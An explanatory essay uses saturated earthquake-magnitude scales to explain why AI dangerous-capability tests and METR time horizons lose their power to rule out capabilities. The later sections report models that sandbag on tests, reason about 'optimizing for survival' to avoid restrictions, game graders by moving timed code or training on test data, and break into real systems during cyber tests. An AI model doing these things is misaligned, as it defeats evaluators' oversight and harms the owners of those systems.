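| 14:49 | First warning, from a magnitude of 7.9 | 3 m / 6 m / 3 m |
| 14:58 | A pressure sensor on the seabed off Iwate registers an abnormal change | |
| 14:59 | The agency reports a first wave of 0.2 m at Ofunato, in Iwate | |
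| about 15:01 | The agency finds that it cannot calculate a moment magnitude | |
| 15:14 | Second warning, after a GPS buoy 10 km offshore rises sharply | 6 m / over 10 m / 6 m |
| 15:30 | Third warning, from buoys and tide gauges | over 10 m in all three |
| about 15:40 | The agency obtains a moment magnitude of 8.8 | |
| 16:00 | The agency revises the quick magnitude to 8.4 | |
| 13 March | The agency revises the moment magnitude to 9.0 | |

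The first large waves reached the coast at around 15:30, so the third warning came too late. The tide gauges at Miyako and Soma measured 8.5 m and 9.3 m before the waves damaged them or cut off their data, so the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) marks both figures "or higher". The agency's surveyors later found traces of the tsunami at heights of up to 16 m in Ofunato, where the first forecast had been 3 m.

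All the corrections in that hour came from measurements of the sea. Ozaki's account shows that the agency used none of the later magnitudes to update a warning. The seabed sensor could have prompted an update about ten minutes earlier, but the agency had no established method for converting the sensor's pressure readings into wave heights at the coast.

The Japan Meteorological Agency's review of the warnings, *東北地方太平洋沖地震による津波被害を踏まえた津波警報の改善の方向性について* (2011), explains why the staff believed the 7.9 estimate. A government committee had forecast an earthquake of about magnitude 8.0 in roughly that place, and this appeared to be it. The staff also saw no unusually strong long waves in the seismograms and no sign that the amplitude was still growing. A separate system, which warns of shaking, had produced an estimate of 8.1 after 105 seconds. The staff set that estimate aside because the system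 had placed the earthquake slightly outside the area where it locates earthquakes reliably. Using the estimate would have made little difference, since that system's magnitude scale also saturates.

The forecasts had a good record too. The review compares forecast and observed heights for 33 earthquakes between April 1999 and June 2011. For magnitudes from the upper 6s to nearly 8, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the waves almost never exceeded them. But this record gave no reason to trust the forecasts for earthquakes too large for $M_j$ to measure.

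### Why moment magnitude came too late

The agency's usual method for moment magnitude needs about ten minutes of recorded waves and another five for the calculation. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because a wave with a period of 200 seconds takes more than three minutes to complete one cycle. A member of the agency's expert panel pointed out that the fault took more than three minutes to finish breaking. The first warning was therefore due before the earthquake reached its full size.

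A moment magnitude at 15:01 would still have been in time for the second warning. To calculate one, the agency relied on broadband seismometers, which record both long and short waves but can go off scale in strong shaking. In earlier earthquakes, some stations in more distant parts of Japan had always stayed within range, but this time nearly all of them went off scale. The agency switched to overseas stations and got its 8.8 about 50 minutes after the earthquake, then reached 9.0 two days later by including longer waves.

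The two measurements failed for different reasons. The broadband seismometers had too narrow a range, and the agency has since installed 80 that can record very strong shaking. $M_j$ had saturated, which better instruments would not have fixed. The agency later compared the 2011 records with those of a magnitude 8.0 earthquake off Hokkaido in 2003. The waves from the two earthquakes looked much alike at periods below 6 seconds, but the 2011 waves were far larger at around 200 seconds.

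The delay mattered because, according to the review, a magnitude of 8.8 at three minutes would have produced a tsunami forecast of 10 m or more for the Pacific coast from Aomori to Chiba. The strong-motion records contained enough information for such an estimate. A method the agency has since adopted reaches 8.8 within 140 seconds when applied to the 2011 data. An 8.8 earthquake has half the moment of a 9.0, but the estimate would have been enough for the warning. The agency had been working on ways to estimate the size of great earthquakes quickly, but none was ready.

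### The effect on evacuation

In July 2011 the government interviewed 870 survivors in shelters and temporary housing. Only about half had heard any tsunami information or call to evacuate before they left. Among those who had heard the major tsunami warning, most said it made them feel a stronger need to leave (53% of 175 people in Iwate and 70% of 161 in Miyagi). The warning seems to have helped, even though its numbers were wrong.

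The interviewers then asked people who had heard a forecast height how they had interpreted it. In Iwate, where the first forecast was 3 m, 31% of 93 people had thought they did not need to evacuate. In Miyagi, where it was 6 m, 15% of 82 people had thought so. Adding 2 of the 14 people in Fukushima brings the total to roughly 43, or 5% of everyone interviewed.

That 5% could be far from the true effect. The survey reached only survivors, so it missed anyone who stayed because of the forecast and drowned. But some people who thought they didn't need to leave may have left anyway, and respondents were recalling their thoughts four months later. The agency cautions that the survey was quick and its samples were small. The difference between the prefectures fits the idea that a lower forecast reassured more people, but Iwate and Miyagi also differ in their sea walls and experience of earlier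 tsunamis.

Of those asked, 63% in Iwate and 74% in Miyagi had not heard that the agency had raised its tsunami height forecasts, most often because they were already escaping. Power cuts had also cut off televisions. The report of a 0.2 m first wave may also have done harm by suggesting that the tsunami was small.

An agency official conceded at a press conference that the mistaken forecast "led to a slow evacuation" (Cyranoski, *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates*). In its 2013 account, the agency is more cautious, saying that the forecast may have led some people to expect the sea walls to hold and possibly contributed to delays. The survey supports the claim that the forecast reassured some people, but it cannot show how many died as a result.

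### The reformed warning

The Japan Meteorological Agency considered waiting for better data but decided against it. According to its March 2012 reform plan, no existing method combined the speed of short waves with the accuracy of long ones, and none would be available for the time being. The agency therefore kept its three-minute target and changed what it does when the quick magnitude estimate may be too low. The new system started on 7 March 2013.

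Before the first warning goes out, the agency now checks $M_j$ against other signs of size:

- **The area of strong shaking.** A longer fault shakes a longer stretch of country. In 2011 this area was about 700 km long, against 300 km for the 2003 earthquake.
- **The long waves.** The new broadband instruments show whether these are much stronger than $M_j$ would suggest.
- **A rough moment magnitude.** The agency calculates it from ground displacement in the strong-motion records, the method that reaches 8.8 for 2011.

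These checks are less precise than a full calculation of moment magnitude, but they only have to show whether $M_j$ might be too low. If they rule that out, the agency uses $M_j$ as before. If $M_j$ seems too low or the result is unclear, the agency instead uses either the largest magnitude that experts expect in that area or the rough estimate from the checks.

Substituting the assumed maximum magnitude for the quick one can greatly change a warning. The plan gives the example of an earthquake off Wakayama, in western Japan, with a quick magnitude of 8.0. Based on that figure, the highest warning would cover 7 stretches of coast, with waves of up to 8 m. With 8.7, then the assumed maximum for that area, it would cover 28, and the forecast for some of them would be 10 m or more.

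In such cases the agency's first warning contains no wave heights. It describes the expected tsunami as "Huge" where the highest warning applies and "High" where the next level does. According to the agency's plan, this is because the magnitude is too uncertain to support a figure in metres and because the change in wording shows people that this is no ordinary earthquake. The agency may also compare the tsunami to the one in 2011. It gives wave heights after about 15 minutes, once it has a moment magnitude or measurements of the sea.

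The Japan Meteorological Agency also reduced its forecast heights from eight classes to five and now announces the top of each class, so a forecast of 3 to 5 m becomes "5 m". The highest class is "over 10 m". While a high tsunami is still on its way, bulletins describe small early waves only as "currently observing", so that people who are evacuating don't hear "0.2 m" and turn back. The main rule, according to its public leaflet, is that the agency bases the first warning for an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more on the maximum size, because the exact size takes time to determine.

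### A top reading as a lower bound

The reform changes how the agency interprets a reading. Suppose that a scale saturates at $C$. Ignoring ordinary measurement error, an earthquake of true size $M$ gives a reading of

$$R = \min(M, C)$$

A reading $R$ well below the scale's ceiling $C$ is an estimate of the true magnitude $M$, but a reading at $C$ shows only that $M$ is at least $C$. On a scale that saturates around 8, a reading of 6.5 means about 6.5, while a reading of 7.9 means about 7.9 or anything larger. The agency's 7.9 was correct as a lower bound, but the agency mistakenly looked it up in the database as if it were an estimate. It was more careful with its broken tide gauges, reporting "8.5 m or higher".

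An earthquake with a reading near the top of the scale isn't necessarily much larger than the reading. The 2003 earthquake had a quick magnitude of 8.0, and the wave heights forecast for it were about right. The reason to act on the larger possibility is that an unnecessary evacuation wastes some hours, but people who stay for a tsunami that tops the sea wall may die. The first warning may also be the only one they hear.

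The agency can't determine from a lower bound how large an earthquake to prepare for, so it has to get that figure elsewhere, which is the weakest part of the new rule. Before 2011, experts expected an earthquake of about magnitude 8.0 off Miyagi, so replacing 7.9 with their maximum would have barely changed the agency's forecast. The rough moment magnitude offers some protection because it doesn't depend on what experts think possible. But the agency acknowledges that its checks can miss some tsunamis altogether, including those caused by undersea landslides, and it relies on offshore sensors for these.

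Assuming the worst can also cause false alarms. When the agency asked for comments on its plans, some people worried that repeated false alarms would teach the public to ignore warnings. The agency accepts some overestimation in the first warning and tries to limit the harm by correcting it quickly. It also uses the ordinary magnitude for ordinary earthquakes, which account for most of its warnings.

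Quick estimates can also be far too high for reasons unrelated to saturation. In October 2026 the agency's system for warning of shaking put an earthquake at magnitude 9.9, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). The earthquake was actually a magnitude 6.9 in Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, and the system had got its location wrong. The alert disrupted trains in parts of the country before the agency cancelled it eight minutes later. Such a reading is not a lower bound, and the remedy is to check the location.

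## Dangerous-capability tests that frontier models have outgrown

Developers usually test for dangerous capabilities with easier, safer tasks that need some of the same skills, because having a model help make a real pathogen or break into a working power station would be too dangerous. If the model fails these tasks, the developer infers that it can't do the dangerous task either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, calls these tests "rule-out" evaluations, and they make up most of its dangerous-capability tests. In early 2026, the leading models passed most such tests across biology, cyberattacks and AI research.

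### The rule-out argument

The argument is that any model that could do the dangerous task could also pass the test, so this model can't do the task because it fails the test.

A model that fails a test easier than the dangerous task can be assumed to lack the dangerous capability, just as someone who can't swim a length of the pool can't swim the English Channel. But passing the test doesn't show that a model has crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic accepts this about its own tests, which stop being useful for ruling out a capability once a model passes them. A pass gives only a lower bound on the model's capability, as the first magnitude for the Tohoku earthquake did for the earthquake's size.

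How much a pass reveals depends on how many harmless models would pass too. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that a model has the dangerous capability, and let $q$ be the share of models without it that pass anyway. If every model with the capability passes, then

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

If $p$ is 10% and only 1 harmless model in 20 passes, a pass raises the probability to 69%. If half of them pass, it rises to 18%, and if they all pass, it stays at 10%. As models improve in general, $q$ approaches 1. People then learn nothing from a pass that would have alarmed them when the test was new, and since no model fails any more, they can't be reassured by a failure either.

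A model that fails a test may still be dangerous, because an attacker may have a route that doesn't need the tested skill, or the testers may not have got the best out of the model. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours, so testing with the standard scaffold alone would have wrongly suggested that the model couldn't match a week of expert work.

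Developers also have a few "rule-in" tests, which are hard enough that a pass counts as evidence for the capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of industry practice, describes a similar progression. Developers look for a skill that attackers need and the model lacks, and if they can't find one, they may simulate a large part of the attack from end to end. These simulations require people and time, which is partly why developers relied for so long on tests that required less of both.

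The table compares Opus 4.6, from February 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a small group of partners in April.

| Test | Mark set for the test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 22% (average expert) | 48% | 57% |
| Long virology tasks, 1 and 2 | 80% | 79%, 91% | 81%, 94% |
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | none | about 100% | 100% |
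| CyberGym, reproducing known software flaws | none | 67% | 83% |
| Speeding up machine-learning code, standard scaffold | 100× | 190× | 399× |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× | 52× |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, harder part | 90% | 66% | 77% |
| Small research projects | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

A test can stop being useful for ruling out a dangerous capability long before models reach the maximum score. The two models still score differently on the virology questions, and both could score much higher. But both are far above the average expert, so neither score can show that a model is below the threshold. On Cybench, by contrast, models have solved every task.

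### Biology

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon. In the version Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, a model meets the upper one if it could significantly help teams with expert backing make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

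Models have outgrown the tests for the lower threshold, but this matters little because the safeguards are already on. Anthropic first applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. In July 2026, it was treating Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons but not with new ones. OpenAI takes the same approach. It treats GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in biology, the level that activates its safeguards, even though the model scored below the median human expert at fixing flawed laboratory protocols (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

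The upper threshold is the harder case. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower marks on all six computational-biology tasks, and Anthropic concluded that its automated tests were largely saturated and no longer gave a meaningful signal. Flaws in the tests may explain some of this. By April, Anthropic had dropped the six tasks because of doubts about how they were specified and scored.

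Anthropic instead ran trials with people. In one, biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience each wrote a full protocol for producing a difficult virus, and graders checked it for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, and those written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3.

In earlier rounds, Anthropic had registered an average below 4.5 as an important signal of increasing capability. In the Opus 4.6 card, it lowered this threshold to 1.8 after experts advised that the stricter figure better reflected the obstacles people meet in a laboratory. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the old threshold but does not meet the new one. The change may well be right, and Anthropic published it two months before the Mythos results, but whether 4.3 is worrying now depends heavily on the experts'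 choice of threshold. The groups were also small, at 10 and 12 people, and the best protocol in each still had two critical failures.

More than a dozen specialists tried to develop catastrophic plans with Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant it gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4, the rating for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The specialists found that it was very good at pulling together published research but poor at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones, and that it tended to overcomplicate things.

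Anthropic also found a harder automated test. The gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics had given a sequence-design task, using unpublished data, to 57 specialists since 2018. On both parts of the task, Mythos Preview's average was better than three quarters of them but below the best. So in April the test still had some room for higher scores, though Anthropic regards the skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents.

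In biology, the saturated scores mostly show that the tests were easy. Models beat the experts' scores on questions and short tasks, but the plans that people wrote with the models' help still had serious flaws. This doesn't prove that the dangerous range is far off. Anthropic called its finding for Opus 4.6 less clear than it would like, partly because restrictions on information limit its understanding of who the attackers are and what they need.

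### Cyberattacks

OpenAI defines High capability in cybersecurity as removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The company used three tests. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. CVE-Bench measures how consistently it can exploit flaws in web applications, and the Cyber Range tests whether it can carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. Scores on the capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

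In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach OpenAI's thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests. It completed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios (80%), while its predecessor completed 8, and it scored 90% on CVE-Bench. OpenAI calls excelling on the three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the safeguards for that level.

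There are good reasons to think the tests were too easy here. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short of High because it wasn't consistent enough, scoring 87% on CVE-Bench, OpenAI's measure of consistency. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, and with about a hundred attempts, a three-point gap could easily be chance. A model also passed a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeded once in 16 tries, on a network with no defenders to stop it.

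The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on longer scenarios, and the model solved none of them. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes it as materially similar to its predecessors, strong on well-defined tasks but unable to keep its reasoning coherent across many stages. The "High" label was a sensible precaution, not a finding that the model could run a serious campaign.

Mythos Preview scores about the same on Cybench as Opus 4.6, which had reached about 100% when given 30 attempts at each puzzle. But Mythos Preview is much better at exploiting flaws in real software. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, although the test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences. It also found previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers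 with little human steering, and in many cases built working exploits for them. The surface-wave scale had similarly hidden the difference in size between the 1960 Chile and 1906 San Francisco earthquakes.

Outside testers found more evidence of capabilities beyond what the maxed-out tests could measure. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which the testers estimated would take an expert over 10 hours. It could not complete another simulation, of the systems that run industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox. Anthropic concluded that the model could, on its own, attack at least small company networks with weak security.

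Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos' cyber capabilities. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, as reported in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). But if both models scored near the maximum, the tie reveals little about which is more capable. A better comparison would use real software or tests hard enough that neither model comes close to a perfect score.

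The claim that scores stop short of the dangerous range is therefore well supported for cyber, although developers can declare a test saturated too early. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its cyber evaluations, including CyberGym, where the model scored 66%. Mythos Preview then scored 83% on CyberGym, so the test could still measure improvement.

Anthropic's safety policy had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities and did not require the company to hold Mythos Preview back. Anthropic restricted access because of what the model had done to real software. In June, the company released the next model in two forms. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lifts the relevant blocks for a small number of trusted partners.

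Harder tests have since made some differences between models measurable again. Anthropic reports results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. The model substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its reported cyber tests.

OpenAI went through the same sequence at a higher level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" capability, the level above High, in its forthcoming Astra model, citing the company's own tests and expert judgement. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI (2026) stated that it was the company's first model to reach that level. Before the release, OpenAI had said that only a group of testers would initially be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

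In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. The co-founder of one security company said its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on its AI testing framework. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell what came of the deadline, and the public cannot check whether the government's tests still separate the strongest models.

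### AI research

When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, its threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model passed most of the automated tests for this ability, some by a wide margin. On the suite of small research projects, even the previous model had scored 0.604, above the cutoff of 0.60.

Opus 4.6 still failed some of these tests, including the harder part of the compiler task. One failure is enough to rule out a capability if any model with that capability would pass the test. Anthropic didn't rely on the compiler failure, presumably because a junior researcher might fail that task too. Its tests measured research ability only indirectly, so once a model had passed most of them, the few remaining failures were weak evidence that it lacked that ability.

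Anthropic instead asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of better tools and scaffolding. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do so. Anthropic followed up with the five who had said yes, several of whose other answers were inconsistent with that view. All five either had had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

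This is weak evidence for such an important decision. The few respondents work for the developer, and the follow-up that Anthropic describes covered only the answers that pointed towards danger. Following up with the other eleven might have changed some minds in the opposite direction. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the outside evaluator METR, notes that the capability finding, and therefore the risk finding, rested primarily on this survey. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release was right but that the formal tests no longer revealed much. As a precaution, Anthropic did write the report on sabotage risk that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

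Anthropic then changed its policy so that a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace. Mythos Preview exceeded the old tests by an even wider margin, and Anthropic reported the scores only for comparison. In a new survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up would have lowered these numbers, but didn't do one this time.

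Anthropic relied mainly on its daily experience of working with Mythos Preview, and gives examples of what goes wrong. The model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user kept finding factual errors, even after asking twice for a check. In another session, it ran about 160 further experiments on code it had already optimised. Most of them reran identical code in the hope of a lucky timing, which an experienced researcher would know proves nothing.

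However, when outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that the same work would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. They also said the problem was unusually suited to automation because it was well defined and gave quick, clear feedback.

That caveat applies to nearly all the tests in this domain. Automatic scoring requires a clear goal and a checkable result, and models do best on tasks that have both. Much of a researcher's job is choosing what to work on and noticing when a result is wrong, and a harder coding problem would raise the test's ceiling without measuring either skill. The saturated scores in AI research therefore show less about the dangerous range than the cyber results do. Models had outgrown the part of the job that these tests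 can measure, but in July 2026 Anthropic still judged Claude Opus 5 to be not close to replacing its researchers.

Four months later, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR had published its own assessment of the company's pace five days earlier. Anthropic based its finding on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy allows this because the threshold covers expected speed-ups as well as observed ones.

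No test score triggered that decision, and the research tests could hardly have done so, since Anthropic had stopped treating them as evidence months before. A forecast can give earlier warning than a test, because the effect of AI speeding up research appears in later models, so measuring current ones comes late. But outsiders can't check a forecast as they can a score, so they must trust the company's judgement about its own future.

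### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an earthquake, a model may be able to tell that it is being tested and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. According to OpenAI, Apollo documented cases in which the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

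Sandbagging, where a model fails a test on purpose, damages the rule-out argument more than saturation does, because it creates false evidence of safety, while a saturated test only stops providing evidence. Apollo found sandbagging only occasionally, and the model's overall rate of covert deception was low. But a model would have more reason to fail a test when the stakes are higher.

Anthropic runs its biology tests on versions of a model without the usual safety training, so that refusals don't lower the scores. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes. Both methods account for open refusals, but neither would catch a model that gives a plausible wrong answer.

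Scores can also be too high because a model games the test. In one research test, Mythos Preview moved the slow part of a computation outside the section that the grader timed. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic caught both tricks and excluded the results. But evaluators increasingly depend on models to help with testing. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit that role.

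A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the disclosures. The incidents also add to the evidence about cyber capability, because the systems were not built as test exercises.

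## METR's time horizon: a scale in human working time that ran short of long tasks

METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's findings on automated research, reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert two hours. Like seismic moment, a time horizon has a true zero and no maximum, whereas a percentage score cannot go above 100. But METR can only estimate a model's time horizon by giving it tasks that it fails, and by the spring of 2026 its suite had too few of those for the strongest models.

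### How METR measures it

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If nobody succeeded, or METR asked nobody to try, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help.

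The model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff check the runs for cheating and rescore them where necessary. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the length of the task:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the two logarithms cancel and the probability of success is one half. METR picks the $h$ and $\alpha$ that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The method resembles item response theory, which puts test-takers and questions on one scale, but METR bases a task's difficulty on human working time instead of the models' results.

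The same curve gives the horizon for any other probability $p$:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes $\alpha$ roughly 0.6. The curve is therefore shallow, and doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only a third.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean an even chance on each task of that length. Stringing short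 tasks together doesn't make a long one either. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do one each.

### How the suite ran out of hard tasks

If a model solved every task in the suite, any increase in $h$ would make its results more probable, so the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. To estimate $h$, METR needs a fair number of failures, ideally including some on tasks so long that the model nearly always fails. In early 2026 its suite had no task longer than 30 hours. The curve for Opus 4.6 still predicts a success rate of about 37% at that length, so the part of the curve below 37% lies beyond the longest task.

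In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new tasks considerably narrowed the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5. But within a month METR had added Opus 4.6, whose interval was wider than ever. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher.

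| Model and suite | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, first suite | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Time Horizon 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Time Horizon 1.1 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

Cotra reported that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In January, she had forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, she thought that forecast was much too low, partly because agents had also written programs, such as web browsers and compilers, that would take a person weeks or months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

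METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest, so the count of 31 makes the evidence look better than it is. With five tasks, one more success raises the observed success rate by 20 percentage points. Around the middle of Opus 4.6's curve, a 20-point difference in success rate corresponds to a fourfold difference in task length.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. The old magnitude scales had similar limits, but a saturated reading looked like any other. A time horizon near the suite's upper limit has a very wide confidence interval, so readers can at least see that the estimate is uncertain.

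METR also stops each run once the model has used a set amount of time or a set number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Long tasks tend to need the most tokens, so a tight limit would turn passes into failures on exactly the tasks that decide a strong model's horizon. The measured horizon would then be too low, without a wider interval as a warning. Harvard's first magnitudes for the Sumatra earthquake were likewise too low because they used too short a range of waves. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. If it didn't, METR can fix the problem by raising the limit, without adding new tasks.

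### How much the analysis matters near the limit

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The software had been penalising steep curves, and removing the penalty lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then examined its other choices and found that most have little effect on the estimates for older models but a large effect on the estimate for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of what the suite can measure.

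| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 h |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 h |
| Give all models the same slope $\alpha$ | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, giving the model credit for tasks it had failed lowers its horizon by a quarter, as the second row shows. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. To make those failures less improbable, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon. So a model's results on tasks of a few minutes can change a horizon of around half a day by several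 hours.

Giving every model the same slope avoids part of this problem. METR tested the alternatives by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The common slope gave the best predictions, which is a good reason to take the figure of about 8 hours seriously.

Errors in the task lengths are harder to deal with. METR found that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overstated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the models that solve them. To correct for this, METR adds more random error to the lengths, measures how the horizon changes and extrapolates back to zero error. The result suggests reducing the strongest models' horizons by around 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from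 0% to 60%.

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, a set of five public research-engineering problems. On one that involves training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 always failed and Opus 4.6 always succeeded. Leaked solutions could explain this, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems outside RE-Bench. METR concluded that a few tasks can now shift a leading model's horizon by hours.

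These alternatives all stay inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last one barely does. But nearly all of them lower the estimate. Unlike the first Tohoku magnitude, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 isn't a lower bound. A regulator who wants a lower bound should use the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours.

METR's method leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time, the number of months in which the best horizon doubles, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the reanalysis.

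This makes sense because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing the rate of growth. An error that grows with task length would change the rate. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short and the growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

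### What a change of tasks changes

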